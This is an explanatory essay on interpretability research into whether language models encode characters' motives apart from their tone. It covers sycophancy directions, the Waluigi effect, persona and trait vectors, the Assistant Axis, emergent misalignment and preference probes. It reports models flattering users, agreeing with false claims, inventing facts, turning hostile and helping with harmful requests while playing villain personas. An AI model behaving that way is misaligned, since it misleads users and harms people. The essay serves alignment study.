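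To tell rival motives apart, researchers need to look at activations and devise situations in which the motives predict different actions. Some have proposed a research programme along these lines. They accept that post-training selects a character, and want to know which of its drives prevail under which pressures. One of their ideas is inverse constitution learning. A constitution here is a document in which a developer sets out the values and priorities a model should have. The inverse task is to work out the model's actual priorities from its behaviour, explanations and activations. If this succeeds, it might let researchers predict when a model's drive to be helpful gives way to its avoidance of harm. But the result may not translate well into English, just as a list of an author's grammatical habits doesn't fully capture her style.

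### Telling a friend from a flatterer

Predicting stories also seems to require some independence between motives and surface semantics. Suppose two characters in a novel tell a young writer, in the same words, that her manuscript is marvellous. One is a sincere friend, and the other is a flatterer who, as an earlier chapter made clear, wants an introduction to her rich uncle. She then asks each of them whether she should give up her job to write.

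Suppose, with invented numbers, that sincere friends advise against it 80% of the time and flatterers 10% of the time. If a model represents only how the two men talk, and both types are equally common, its best prediction is "don't" with 45% probability for each. On average, it will assign about 51% probability to the advice that actually follows. A model that represents their motives will assign 75%. Pre-training rewards such improvements, so if models learn to simulate diverse characters during pre-training, as Anthropic proposes, they should come to represent motives that the wording alone doesn't determine.

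Some evidence suggests a related distinction inside models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared a model's agreement with users' true claims to its agreement with false ones, such as that 18 − 12 is 5. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody had suggested an answer, and found a direction for each kind of agreement. In a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the two directions were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but the cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. Steering along the direction for false agreement made the model agree with more false claims and hardly affected how often it agreed with true ones.

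Vennemeyer and colleagues also found a separate direction for gushing praise of the user, which they could strengthen without making the model agree more often. At least on these tasks, then, the model's flattering tone could be controlled separately from its tendency to give in to the user.

It is less clear whether motive distinguishes the two kinds of agreement. The paper defined them by whether the user's claim was true, so the directions may have separated because the model represents whether a claim is true. A flatterer agrees in order to please, even when the claim is true. A better comparison would pair him with a sincere friend who agrees with the same claim, so that only their motives differ.

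A more general gap in the prediction argument is that it shows a model needs certain information but not how the model stores it. When the writer asks her question, a transformer can attend to the earlier chapter and work out the flatterer's advice then, without having stored his motive while he was praising her. Or it could represent "false friend" as a single type of character that combines a warm manner with a selfish aim. Either method would produce the right continuation without giving researchers a motive they could change while leaving the rest of the character alone.

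### One mechanism for many characters

A network that stored every combination of 50 manners of speaking and 20 motives as its own type would need 1,000 types. If it represented manner and motive separately, it would need only 70 components, and it could also form combinations absent from its training data, such as a character who talks like a pirate and is devoted to his patients' recovery.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) distinguishes evaluative representations from descriptive ones. Representing an ice cream as cold describes it, while representing it as good evaluates it from the current character's point of view. Characters favour different things, but they behave similarly towards whatever they favour. They pick it, praise it and defend it against criticism. This makes choice a particularly good candidate for reuse, because a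 network could learn the behaviour once and apply it to every character, with only the favoured things changing. Gilg and colleagues find that preference representations partly overlap between characters.

But separate storage is only worthwhile if warm characters are exploitative, or brusque ones honest, often enough. In the earlier invented sample of 100 doctors, 90 were either warm and honest or brusque and exploitative. A single number running from one type to the other would get the motive right for those 90, and a second number would help only with the remaining ten. A network that is short of space might do better to use it for something else, while one with space to spare could keep many separate mechanisms.

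Inferring a shared mechanism from a shared description is also risky. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that kinds of sycophancy that sound like one thing are separate, and they conclude more generally that behaviours with the same label needn't have the same mechanism. "Favoured by the pirate" and "favoured by the doctor" also sound like two instances of one thing, but they could have different mechanisms too.

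Even if all characters shared one mechanism for preference, something would still have to determine what each of them prefers. Suppose the network infers that a character wants treasure from the fact that he says "arr". The same mechanism may turn both the pirate's and the doctor's preferences into choices, but the pirate's motive still depends on how he speaks. The economy argument is therefore better evidence that models represent preference separately from speaking style than that they can vary it independently of that style.

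### The Waluigi effect

A 2023 claim called the Waluigi effect extends the idea of economical description to the relation between a character and its moral opposite. According to *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, the claim is that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of the model. The effect is named after Waluigi, the disreputable counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi.

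The argument is that opposite characters share most of their description. Suppose ten traits define a character, each from a list of 1,000. Identifying one trait takes about ten yes-or-no questions, so identifying all ten takes about 100. Another ten questions settle whether the character is for or against each one, as when one politician supports a tax and another opposes it. After those 110 questions, one more instruction, to reverse the last ten answers, specifies the exact opposite. By this reasoning, a developer who has trained a model to play a very particular kind of honest assistant has also supplied most of the information needed to specify a very particular kind of liar.

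If networks encoded characters in this way, motive would be a small and easily reversed part of the whole, like the third coordinate in the example of the two doctors. But a change that is short to describe in a code people devised isn't necessarily small inside a network. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* suggests a further limit. Optimising for a simple property shouldn't make its opposite easier to elicit if both are already present in the training text. Rudeness, for instance, is easy to find in ordinary text without first defining politeness.

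Good behaviour is evidence that a character is not a villain, even though a villain can fake it. Some proponents overlooked this when they claimed that long conversations tend to end with the villain in charge. They argued that good behaviour never rules out the villain, whereas one sufficiently bad act rules out the hero. But suppose Luigi is always polite, Waluigi is polite half the time, and they start out equally likely. Each polite reply doubles the odds in favour of Luigi, so after five the odds are 32 to 1. However long the conversation lasts, the chance of seeing any rude reply never exceeds 50%, the initial chance that the character was Waluigi. A model that takes only the last few replies into account could still drift towards the villain, because it would keep losing the evidence for Luigi.

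*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) supports a similar conclusion with a theorem. It treats a model as a weighted pool of components, each favouring some outputs over others. If training strengthens the Luigi component but the pool as a whole can change only slightly, a component that pulls the other way must appear or grow. For example, if Luigi's extra pull is 3 units and the total may move by at most 1, something else must pull back by at least 2. The conclusion depends on this limit, and developers train chat models in order to change their behaviour. The theorem doesn't show how often real training stays within the limit.

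The evidence from actual models was mostly anecdotal. Users had found prompts that made chatbots enthusiastically break their rules, and in several conversations Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile and stayed that way. Such cases couldn't show whether training for good behaviour had made bad behaviour easier to elicit, because that would require comparing the same model before and after the training. Poor training would also explain a hostile chatbot. Even if the effect is real, these examples are weak evidence that motive can be separated from tone, because Bing's tone changed along with its apparent aims.

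### Beliefs and desires

Philosophers have long debated a similar separation in people. David Hume wrote, "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions", and the modern Humean theory of motivation develops this idea. *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu, 2008) defends a strong version of the theory, on which action requires only a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. It also holds that reasoning can change a desire only if it starts from another desire. On this view, a swindling doctor who learns more about surgery will still want to swindle, unless the new facts bear on something else he wants.

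Many Humeans explain the difference between beliefs and desires by their direction of fit, an idea that *Direction of Fit* (2013) introduces. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, and desires are supposed to get the world to fit them. If a doctor believes that her patient is well when he is ill, her belief is mistaken. But if she wants him to be well, his illness doesn't make her desire mistaken, and she has a reason to treat him.

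One Humean argument is that people with the same beliefs can be motivated differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* gives the example of people who believe they have a duty to contribute to famine relief. Some write a cheque to Oxfam, while others feel no inclination to. Similarly, two doctors could agree that an operation is needless, painful and lucrative, but only one would schedule it. If beliefs and desires are distinct in this way, the same description of the world can go with opposite desires.

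Anti-Humeans, including Thomas Nagel and John McDowell, hold that a moral belief can motivate someone without a prior desire. Some of them think that some states are both beliefs and desires, and PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* calls them "besire" theorists. Anti-Humeans can explain the Oxfam case by saying that the person who doesn't give may have different beliefs, or may have a competing motive that outweighs the moral one. Certain virtue theorists say that only someone who fully understands a situation will reliably be moved to act well. If they are right, the swindler doesn't fully grasp what he is doing to his patients. Changing his motive would require changing how he sees them, and he would probably then describe them differently.

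The Humean view has only limited bearing on language models. If it is correct, two characters can share all their beliefs and want opposite things, and a good predictor of text should be able to represent both characters. But the view only concerns what is possible. Characters' beliefs and desires could still be very strongly correlated, and a network could have learned to treat one as a sign of the other. The view also has no implications for tone or vocabulary, since how a character talks is neither a belief nor a desire.

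A model's representation of a character's desire works more like a belief than a desire. "The doctor wants money" describes the story, and it is wrong if the story turns out otherwise. A described motive therefore has the same direction of fit as the doctor's topic and style, since all three are facts about him that the model has to get right. Only an operative motive resembles a desire in Hume's sense. The Humean view is thus a better reason to distinguish described motives from operative ones than to expect either to be independent of surface semantics.

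## What organises the map of characters inside a model?

If a model stores what characters want separately from how they sound, the separation should leave some trace in its activations. Since 2025, several teams have computed vectors for many characters or traits and compared them. These comparisons produce a kind of map, where characters with similar activations lie close together. The map might group all the doctors together, or all the swindlers, whatever their trade. But which characters lie close together also depends on how the researchers obtained the vectors.

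### How to extract a trait vector

Most of these maps use some version of the method in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which demonstrated it on two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the steps in detail. For the trait "evil", they are roughly these:

1. Write two contrasting prompts, one that calls for an evil character and one that calls for a harmless character.
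2. Put the same questions to the model under both prompts. One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet that has a lot of cash in it. The evil character's advice is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty.
3. Have another language model, the judge, score each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expresses the intended character and how coherent it is. Discard replies with low scores.
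4. Record the activations at one layer for every token of each remaining reply, and average them. Then average over all the evil replies and, separately, over all the harmless ones.
5. Subtract the harmless average from the evil average. The difference is the trait vector.

The researchers then check the vector, v, by steering with it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues add c × μ × v/|v| to the activations, where μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, so c = 0.5 would mean a push half as long as a typical activation. If the model starts giving evil advice, the vector has some influence on the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) point out in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* that other vectors may influence the trait too, and that the vector may not represent it completely.

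A bard or a consultant has no obvious opposite, so whole characters need a slightly different method. Researchers average the model's activations over a character's replies, then subtract the average over all the characters on their list.

### How wording gets into the vector

Subtraction removes whatever the two sets of replies have in common. The evil and harmless characters answer the same questions, so the topic largely cancels out. Any differences between the replies remain, and a model told to be evil will probably sneer as well as give bad advice. The averages in step 4 are taken over the words of the replies, so the vector includes both the sneering tone and the malice.

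The judge can make this worse, because it is given only the text and keeps the replies that express the trait most plainly. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) kept only replies that scored above 70 or below 30 on a scale between two opposite traits. A reply in which a doctor recommends a needless scan in a caring voice might well score in the middle and be excluded, although such replies would help to separate what a character wants from how he sounds.

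Names in the prompts also affect the map. Geng and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 7B that it was, for example, Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. They used names because the model often failed to express negative traits when the prompt gave only the trait word. On 220 traits, the match between the model's map and human judgements was 0.775 with names and 0.635 without. Most of the structure evidently doesn't depend on names, but a name also brings in whatever else the model associates with the character, including how the character talks.

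Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether the format of the text matters. They extracted three "evil" vectors from OLMo 3 7B, one each from dialogue, narration, and descriptions of what a man called Alex would do. Without steering, the model's average score for evil was below 2 out of 100 in every format. Steering with each vector raised the score in all three formats, although one of the nine increases was not statistically significant. The narration vector raised the dialogue score by 25.5 points, compared with 18.8 for the dialogue vector, so the vectors must contain something that isn't specific to a format.

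But the formats did bring out different facets of the trait. The vectors for "evil" and "impolite" also changed in parallel during pre-training, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues suspect that the two are intertwined. They define evil as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people, which is an aim, while impoliteness is mostly a matter of style.

Some researchers want to capture a character's style. *The Geometry of Persona* (2025), for instance, describes an encoder, a network that turns text into a vector, which trains on random groups of three sentences by the same character. The paper explains that, because the content changes with every draw, the encoder has to ignore it and keep what is constant in the character's voice. A vector from such an encoder represents how the character sounds, even if it is named after a personality trait.

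Even the length of a description can change how far apart characters are on the map. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that the average distance between personas in a Qwen model was 14.38 when the prompts specified only age and gender. It fell to 9.79 when the prompts added education, decision style and background, and to 5.41 with a still richer description. One would expect people with fuller biographies to differ more, but perhaps longer descriptions have more in common as texts.

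### Warmth and competence

Geng and colleagues compared a model's map of traits with people's. The human map came from an online quiz in which volunteers gave more than 77 million ratings of some 2,000 fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Two traits are close on this map if characters who rate high on one tend to rate high on the other. They are close on the model's map if their vectors, taken from layer 20, are correlated. Across the 73,920 pairs formed by 385 traits, the correlation between the two maps was 0.77.

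The model's two main axes were social warmth and intellectual competence, which psychologists had already identified in studies of how people judge one another. Warmth is more relevant here because it mixes manner and motive. A warm person sounds friendly, and people tend to assume that he means well. The flatterer who praises the young writer's manuscript sounds as warm as her sincere friend, so a vector that depends on their tone will put them close together.

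The volunteers rated only characters from stories they knew, so they could consider both a character's schemes and his tone. The match with their ratings is therefore evidence that the model has learned which traits people think go together, including some that concern aims. One would expect such a correlation if models learn characters as bundles of traits. It doesn't show whether anyone could change a character's aims on this map and keep his tone.

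### The Assistant Axis: role, style or aims?

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped characters instead of traits in *The Assistant Axis*. With help from Claude, they listed 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play each one. Pairing five prompts with 240 questions gave 1,200 replies per role. They averaged each role's activations at the middle layer and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the characters differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation.

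In all three models, the first direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards, ghosts and leviathans, to reviewers, evaluators and consultants. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, the Assistant was 0.03 from the consultants' end, whereas on each of the next nine directions it was at least 0.27 from either end. Lu and colleagues defined an Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average for the other characters. It was similar to the first direction, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. Because the axis is a difference, it leaves out any features that the other characters share with the Assistant.

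Some evidence suggests that the axis concerns role, meaning who the model claims to be. When Qwen was prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After being steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo.

Further steering changed the style, and Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, poetic prose. The traits associated with the two ends of the axis also largely describe manner, with "transparent" and "grounded" at the Assistant's end and "enigmatic" and "dramatic" at the other.

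The user's latest message also strongly predicts a reply's position on the axis. Lu and colleagues ran users' messages through a small, separate embedding model, and the resulting embeddings explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model close to the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away. The axis may still reflect more than style, since a message can prompt a change of aims as well as of tone, but these results make a shift along it weak evidence of a hidden motive.

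The axis does affect conduct. When prompts told the models to play characters likely to help with harmful requests, 65% to 89% of the replies were harmful. Steering towards the Assistant lowered the rate significantly, and the models usually redirected the user to something harmless instead of refusing. In Qwen and Llama, Lu and colleagues also set a minimum position along the axis and raised any activation below it to that minimum. This reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without impairing the models' performance on tests of general ability.

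Distance from the Assistant is a poor measure of what a character wants. Lu and colleagues had a model answer an innocuous question in some role, recorded its position on the axis, and then made a harmful request. Position correlated with harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52, explaining 15–27% of the variation. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. If the axis mainly measured aims, they would be at opposite ends. It probably measures role and some of the style that comes with it, and conduct changes because a different sort of character is speaking.

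Even before post-training, steering a model towards the Assistant seems to change a character's role and its benevolence together. When Lu and colleagues steered two pre-trained models this way, completions of "My job is to" more often described therapists and consultants, and the models' self-descriptions more often included traits such as "friendly" and "kind".

Characters' aims may matter more in the later directions. Qwen's third direction had caregivers, counsellors and healers at one end and hackers, spies and saboteurs at the other. This looks like a contrast between helping and harming, but the robot was also at the saboteurs' end, and Lu and colleagues tentatively describe the contrast as empathetic versus blunt, which is closer to tone. In Llama, the third direction had altruists at one end and mathematicians at the other.

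The order of the directions also depends on which characters are chosen. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the characters vary along them, and a list that includes both consultants and leviathans varies widely in role. If all 275 characters had been doctors, half of them dishonest, honesty might have come first.

### Nihilists next to utilitarians

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) mapped how language models represent 14 personas, each defined by a personality trait, an ethical theory or a political view. For each persona, they used 300 statements that fitted it and 300 that didn't, all written by a language model. They ran the statements through three other models (Llama 3 8B, Granite 7B and Mistral 7B), each with 32 layers, and recorded the activations at the last token of every sentence. The activations for different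 personas differed strongly only in the final third of the layers.

They then looked for the entries in Llama's last-layer activations that were most characteristic of each persona. The ethical theories shared the most entries, at 17.6% of the vector (about 720 of 4,096). The political views had the most unique entries, at 2.1% to 5.5% of the vector for each view (roughly 86 to 225). These percentages can't be compared directly because the first measures shared entries and the others measure unique ones.

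Moral nihilism and utilitarianism were among the views that overlapped, even though a utilitarian thinks that people ought to do whatever produces the most well-being and a nihilist thinks that nothing is morally right or wrong. Both views are about morality in general, while the political statements are about more concrete and varied matters, such as immigration and marriage. Topic and vocabulary could therefore explain this part of the map at least as well as values could. A text-encoder baseline would help to tell the two explanations apart.

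The models in this experiment were also only reading the statements, so the activations reflect points of view described in the text, not ones the models were acting on. The layers where those points of view look most distinct may not be the ones that matter most for conduct. When Zeng and colleagues steered models with trait vectors, the best layer differed between the models. It was most often layer 20 in Qwen3 8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b.

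### Adjusting one trait at a time

If traits had separate controls, researchers could strengthen one without changing the others. Anthropic showed that steering with a single vector has the expected effect. The "sycophancy" vector, for example, made a model flatter the user, and the "hallucination" vector made it invent facts. But steering against a trait that a model had acquired in training weakened the model's general abilities as well as the trait. Adding the unwanted vector during training, so that training pushed the model less towards the trait, caused little or no such loss.

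Zeng and colleagues tested how traits combine by steering Qwen3 8B with two vectors at once, at full strength, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these scores with those from steering with one vector alone.

| Result of steering with two traits | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both traits stayed strong | 64 | 37% |
| One stayed strong and the other fell by more than 20 points | 67 | 39% |
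| Both fell by more than 20 points | 40 | 23% |

In all 40 pairs where both traits fell, the model had shown neither trait strongly before steering. So the traits interfere with each other a good deal, but some of this interference may come just from the size of two full-strength pushes. Zeng and colleagues didn't check this with random vectors of the same length.

Their results are less informative about motives. The most steerable traits were mostly exaggerated styles, and "hyperbolic" ranked first in both models. The traits closest to motives, such as "goal-oriented" and "ethical", already scored high without steering, so they had little room to rise.

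*Persona Cartography* (2026) changed the model's parameters instead of its activations, by training adapters (small sets of extra parameters) to amplify or suppress each of the Big Five traits. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the ten adapters moved its own trait more than any other, but they weren't completely independent. Combining an adapter for lower conscientiousness with one for higher extraversion gave scores on those two traits close to what each adapter produced alone, but the effects on the other three traits were harder to predict. Even a control adapter, meant to leave all five traits unchanged, changed how often the model apologised for mistakes it hadn't made, by almost as much as the adapter for higher agreeableness did.

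Agreeableness also shows why a trait isn't a motive. The researchers' definition included both compliance, which is a manner, and altruism, which is an aim, so a single control for agreeableness changes both. When they made the model less agreeable, it complied with harmful requests *more* often, although a less compliant character might be expected to refuse more. Presumably the loss of altruism outweighed the loss of compliance.

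The same researchers also looked for traits without starting from human ones. They generated 2,500 simulated conversations, had Llama answer a 72-item questionnaire after each, and found four groups of answers that varied together, which they named tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. All four describe how a speaker behaves in conversation rather than what the speaker wants, though a questionnaire with other items might have given other groups. Adapters trained to increase initiative and adapters trained to decrease it both reduced epistemic caution, so training did not cleanly separate those two traits.

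### The map after harmful training

Training can change a character a great deal while leaving the map largely unchanged. *Intrinsic Guardrails* (Aneja, Mittal and colleagues) mapped personality traits in models before and after training on narrow data that led to emergent misalignment. The traits kept nearly the same positions relative to one another. This is compatible with a large change in the Assistant, which can move to a different place on the map without changing how the traits are arranged.

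Aneja and colleagues also intervened on directions for social valence, roughly how good or bad a character is towards others, including the vector for "evil". Removing such directions raised the rate of misaligned answers above 40%, and amplifying them lowered it below 3%. Removing "evil" makes a model worse because it deletes the whole contrast, including the good end. Vectors from the original model also worked in the misaligned versions without adjustment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also connect the effect to representations of characters.

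Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable trait vectors within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pre-training, and vectors from early in pre-training could still steer the finished chat model.

Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They test this by having models answer a morality questionnaire in different roles and measuring how much the answers vary between roles and within each one. The two claims could both be true, since a model's trait vectors might keep their arrangement while the model gets worse at using them to play a particular character.

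The result on valence matters more for separability because a single direction had a large effect on conduct. But valence, like warmth, is ambiguous, since a "good" character can be one who means well or one who sounds pleasant. A misaligned model that threatens its users does neither, so it can't distinguish the two senses. A polite swindler would be a better test, because removing a direction for pleasantness should make him less polite, while removing one for benevolence should change him little.

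### Neighbours with different motives

Two characters, like the kind doctor and the exploitative one, can lie close together on one of these maps merely because they share a profession or a tone of voice. Distance is an equally unreliable sign of different motives. The earliest trait vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract during pre-training had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final versions, yet they already steered the model towards the same traits.

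Another problem is that the prompts tell the model which character or trait to portray. The vector for "greedy" comes from replies in which the model was performing greed for a judge, so it may have more to do with how greed is written than with how a greedy character makes decisions. To find out, researchers need a choice that the prompt doesn't dictate and an answer too short to have a style. For example, they could give the healer and the swindler a series of patients and have them reply only "A" for a scan or "B" for no scan. A vector would be a good candidate for a representation of motive if it predicted their answers for the healthy, well-insured patients better than a text encoder could, and if steering with it changed those answers but not the doctors' bedside manner.

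## Do different characters share one representation of what they prefer?

Gilg and colleagues had two language models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, choose between many pairs of tasks, and found a direction in the activations that predicted the Assistant's choices. The same direction also predicted, to some degree, the choices of a sadistic character whose preferences run against the Assistant's. This is the most direct evidence so far that a model represents what a character wants in a form shared with other characters. Whether that form is also independent of wording depends on details of the experiments.

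### From choices to utilities

The study used 6,000 tasks from five public collections: questions people had asked ChatGPT, short instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and requests that bring two values into conflict. The model saw two tasks at a time and chose which one to complete. Gilg and colleagues turned these choices into a score for each task using a method from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), in which 23 models chose between states of the world such as "You receive a pet parrot".

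The method treats the appeal of an option x as a number that varies a little from one choice to the next, with an average μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The average is the option's utility. The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. A computer adjusts the utilities until the predicted probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible.

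Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model picks writing a limerick over proving a theorem 84% of the time, and proving a theorem over writing a phishing email 69% of the time. If the denominator is 1 for every pair, the first gap in utility is 1 and the second is 0.5. Setting the theorem's utility to 0 puts the limerick at 1 and the phishing email at −0.5. The gap between the limerick and the phishing email is then 1.5, so the model should pick the limerick about 93% of the time, though that pair hasn't been tested. If it picked the limerick only 40% of the time, its preferences would form a cycle, and no set of utilities could fit them.

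The predictions depend only on the differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility would leave them unchanged. A utility can show how much the model likes a task compared with other tasks, but not whether it likes the task in any absolute sense. A good fit to a single scale is still informative, because circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, can't be placed on one. Mazeika and colleagues found that these made up less than 1% of the triples they sampled from the largest models.

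### What the probe adds to the text

Gilg and colleagues then ran each task through the model by itself, with no choice to make. They recorded the activations at the marker that ends the user's message and trained a linear probe on them to predict the task's utility. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. Gilg and colleagues call the probe's direction the preference vector.

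These high correlations don't by themselves show that the probe has found a preference. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, says that Gemma strongly favours mathematics and fiction and avoids harmful requests, so a probe could do well just by detecting a task's topic. To check for this, the researchers trained the probe on 13 topics and tested it on a fourteenth, repeating this for every topic. The correlation dropped only slightly for Gemma, to 0.834, and for Qwen it dropped to 0.872.

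They also trained a text-encoder baseline using an embedding model with 8 billion parameters. The probes on the language models' own activations did better, especially on unfamiliar topics.

The choice of embedding model makes a large difference here. The earlier report used one with 22 million parameters, which reached a correlation of 0.35 on unfamiliar topics, compared with 0.82 for Gemma's activations. After a reader objected that this baseline was unfair, the author switched to the larger embedding model. It did almost as well as the activations of Gemma before post-training, which had reached 0.63, so roughly half of the original gap was due to the smaller model's weakness.

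### One task, two characters

A more demanding test keeps the requests fixed and changes the character. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each as a harmless request on the same topic. They added a reply that fulfilled each request and computed the probe's score at the end of the reply. They did this for the Assistant and again with a prompt describing Damien Kross, a man who values cruelty for its own sake. The table gives the average score for the harmful requests minus the average for the harmless ones.

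| Character | Probe on Gemma's activations | Probe on the text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Damien Kross | +1.15 | −1.01 |

Under the Assistant, harmless tasks score higher on both probes. Under Kross, the order reverses on Gemma's activations but not on the text encoder.

This result would be hard to interpret without the encoder. Kross's prompt mentions threatening messages, sabotage and manipulative schemes, and harmful requests share that vocabulary. The overlap alone could raise their scores, even if nothing in the model represented what Kross wants. The encoder received the same conversation, so its probe could use the same overlap. The encoder probe's gap shrank by 2.22 points, while the Gemma probe's moved by 5.67. Both probes predict the same utilities, so their scales should be roughly comparable. If they are, the text could account for about two-fifths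 of the shift.

A change in what the model represents as desirable could well explain the rest, but so could a record of whether the reply was in character. Kross would give a harmful reply and not a harmless one, so the activations may reflect that difference by the end of the reply. A reader of the earlier report worried similarly that the probe might detect what is likely to appear in the answer. The author replied that the probe learns from single tasks, outside any choice between them. That answer is reasonable for the training data, but less so for a score taken after the researchers have supplied the reply.

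The results vary by model and position, so they don't settle whether different characters share one representation of what they prefer. Under Kross, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks reversed cleanly only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap narrowed without crossing zero. As a control, Gilg and colleagues used Aura, an AI character who believes she has experiences of her own. Her prompt also narrowed the gap but never reversed it, so introducing a new character doesn't always cause a reversal.

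The encoder baseline is also not entirely neutral. When a prompt told the model always to lie, the encoder's scores for true and false statements reversed. Gilg and colleagues rightly take this to show that the encoder is a strong competitor. It also means that the encoder's probe, which they trained to predict preferences, picks up some evaluation.

Smaller changes to the prompt give cleaner results. In one experiment, the researchers wrote ten-sentence biographies and changed a single sentence, so that the character was either fascinated by TED talks on AI or found them painfully dull. They compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. The score for the task that matched the changed sentence rose the most in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. In another experiment, a prompt set two preferences against each other, such as loving mathematics and hating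 cheese, and the tasks included mathematical problems about cheese. Shifts in the probe's scores correlated with shifts in the model's choices at 0.88. The prompt states both preferences but doesn't determine which one outweighs the other, so the probe must be tracking something about how the model resolves the conflict.

### Changing a choice

To test whether the preference vector affects Gemma's choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the model's activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. The vector they added was 6% of the typical length of an activation. Gemma then picked the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. When they swapped the addition and subtraction, it picked that same task about 1% of the time. This also held when one task was harmful and the other harmless. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

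Pushing only one of the two tasks had about half the effect of pushing both. When both tasks were harmless, pushing one down reliably made Gemma choose the other, but pushing one up made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. The researchers suspect that the Assistant already values most ordinary tasks about as highly as it can.

The vector controlled choices only in layers 17 to 26, while the probe was most accurate at layer 32. This may be why the earlier report, which steered with a probe from layer 31, shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points, and on tasks where the model was already undecided. When the researchers copied the activation at the end of the user's message from a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order, the choice flipped in 57% of cases. The effect came mainly from layers 25 to 34. So Gemma may first evaluate each task as it processes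 the words describing it, then store a decision at the end of the message.

But the model doesn't need the preference vector to choose. When Gilg and colleagues deleted that direction from the activations, 98% to 99% of Gemma's choices stayed the same. Deleting a random direction had a larger effect, which is unexpected if the vector holds the model's preferences. The researchers' simplest explanation is that the choice also depends on many other directions, though they acknowledge that deleting one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to reveal much.

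In Qwen, the probe predicted preferences well, but steering with the vector had little effect on choices. At the most closely tested layer, the probe's correlation was 0.946, yet steering moved choices by only 6 points in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Much stronger steering, up to twice the length of a typical activation, never moved them by more than 17 points. Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, and single-direction steering is known to work less well in such networks. That may explain the weak effect, but so far the evidence that this representation controls choice comes from only one model.

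### Seven characters

The results so far could all hold even if the representation were specific to the Assistant. To test whether other characters share it, Gilg and colleagues chose six with different preferences: Kross, Aura, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian and a slacker. They measured each character's utilities separately, then applied the Assistant's probe to Gemma's activations while it played that character.

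Kross is the most interesting case because his utilities correlate with the Assistant's at −0.146, so he slightly tends to like what the Assistant dislikes. If the probe had learned only the Assistant's tastes, its predictions should have correlated negatively with Kross's utilities, but they correlated positively, at 0.243. So when Gemma plays Kross, the activations for a task shift along the Assistant's preference vector in the direction of what Kross wants.

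However, the shift is small, as a correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variation in Kross's preferences. The result also seems to depend on the set-up. In the earlier report, which used a neighbouring layer, a different marker and another set of tasks, the Assistant's probe scored −0.16 on Kross, while a probe trained on a theatrical villain scored 0.68. This suggests that Kross shares a representation of preference with other characters, but that a probe trained on the Assistant is a poor way to find it.

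This part of the study uses the Assistant's utilities as the baseline, not a text encoder. That rules out the probe merely tracking the Assistant's preferences, but some of the improvement could still come from the wording of the characters' prompts.

Steering transferred across characters much better than prediction did. Across the six characters, steering with the Assistant's vector moved the probability of choosing a task from about 5% to about 95%. Even Kross picked helpful tasks when the researchers steered him toward them. The vector can explain little of what Kross prefers and still control his choices almost completely if characters share a mechanism for choosing but differ in what they favour, as we would expect from the economy argument.

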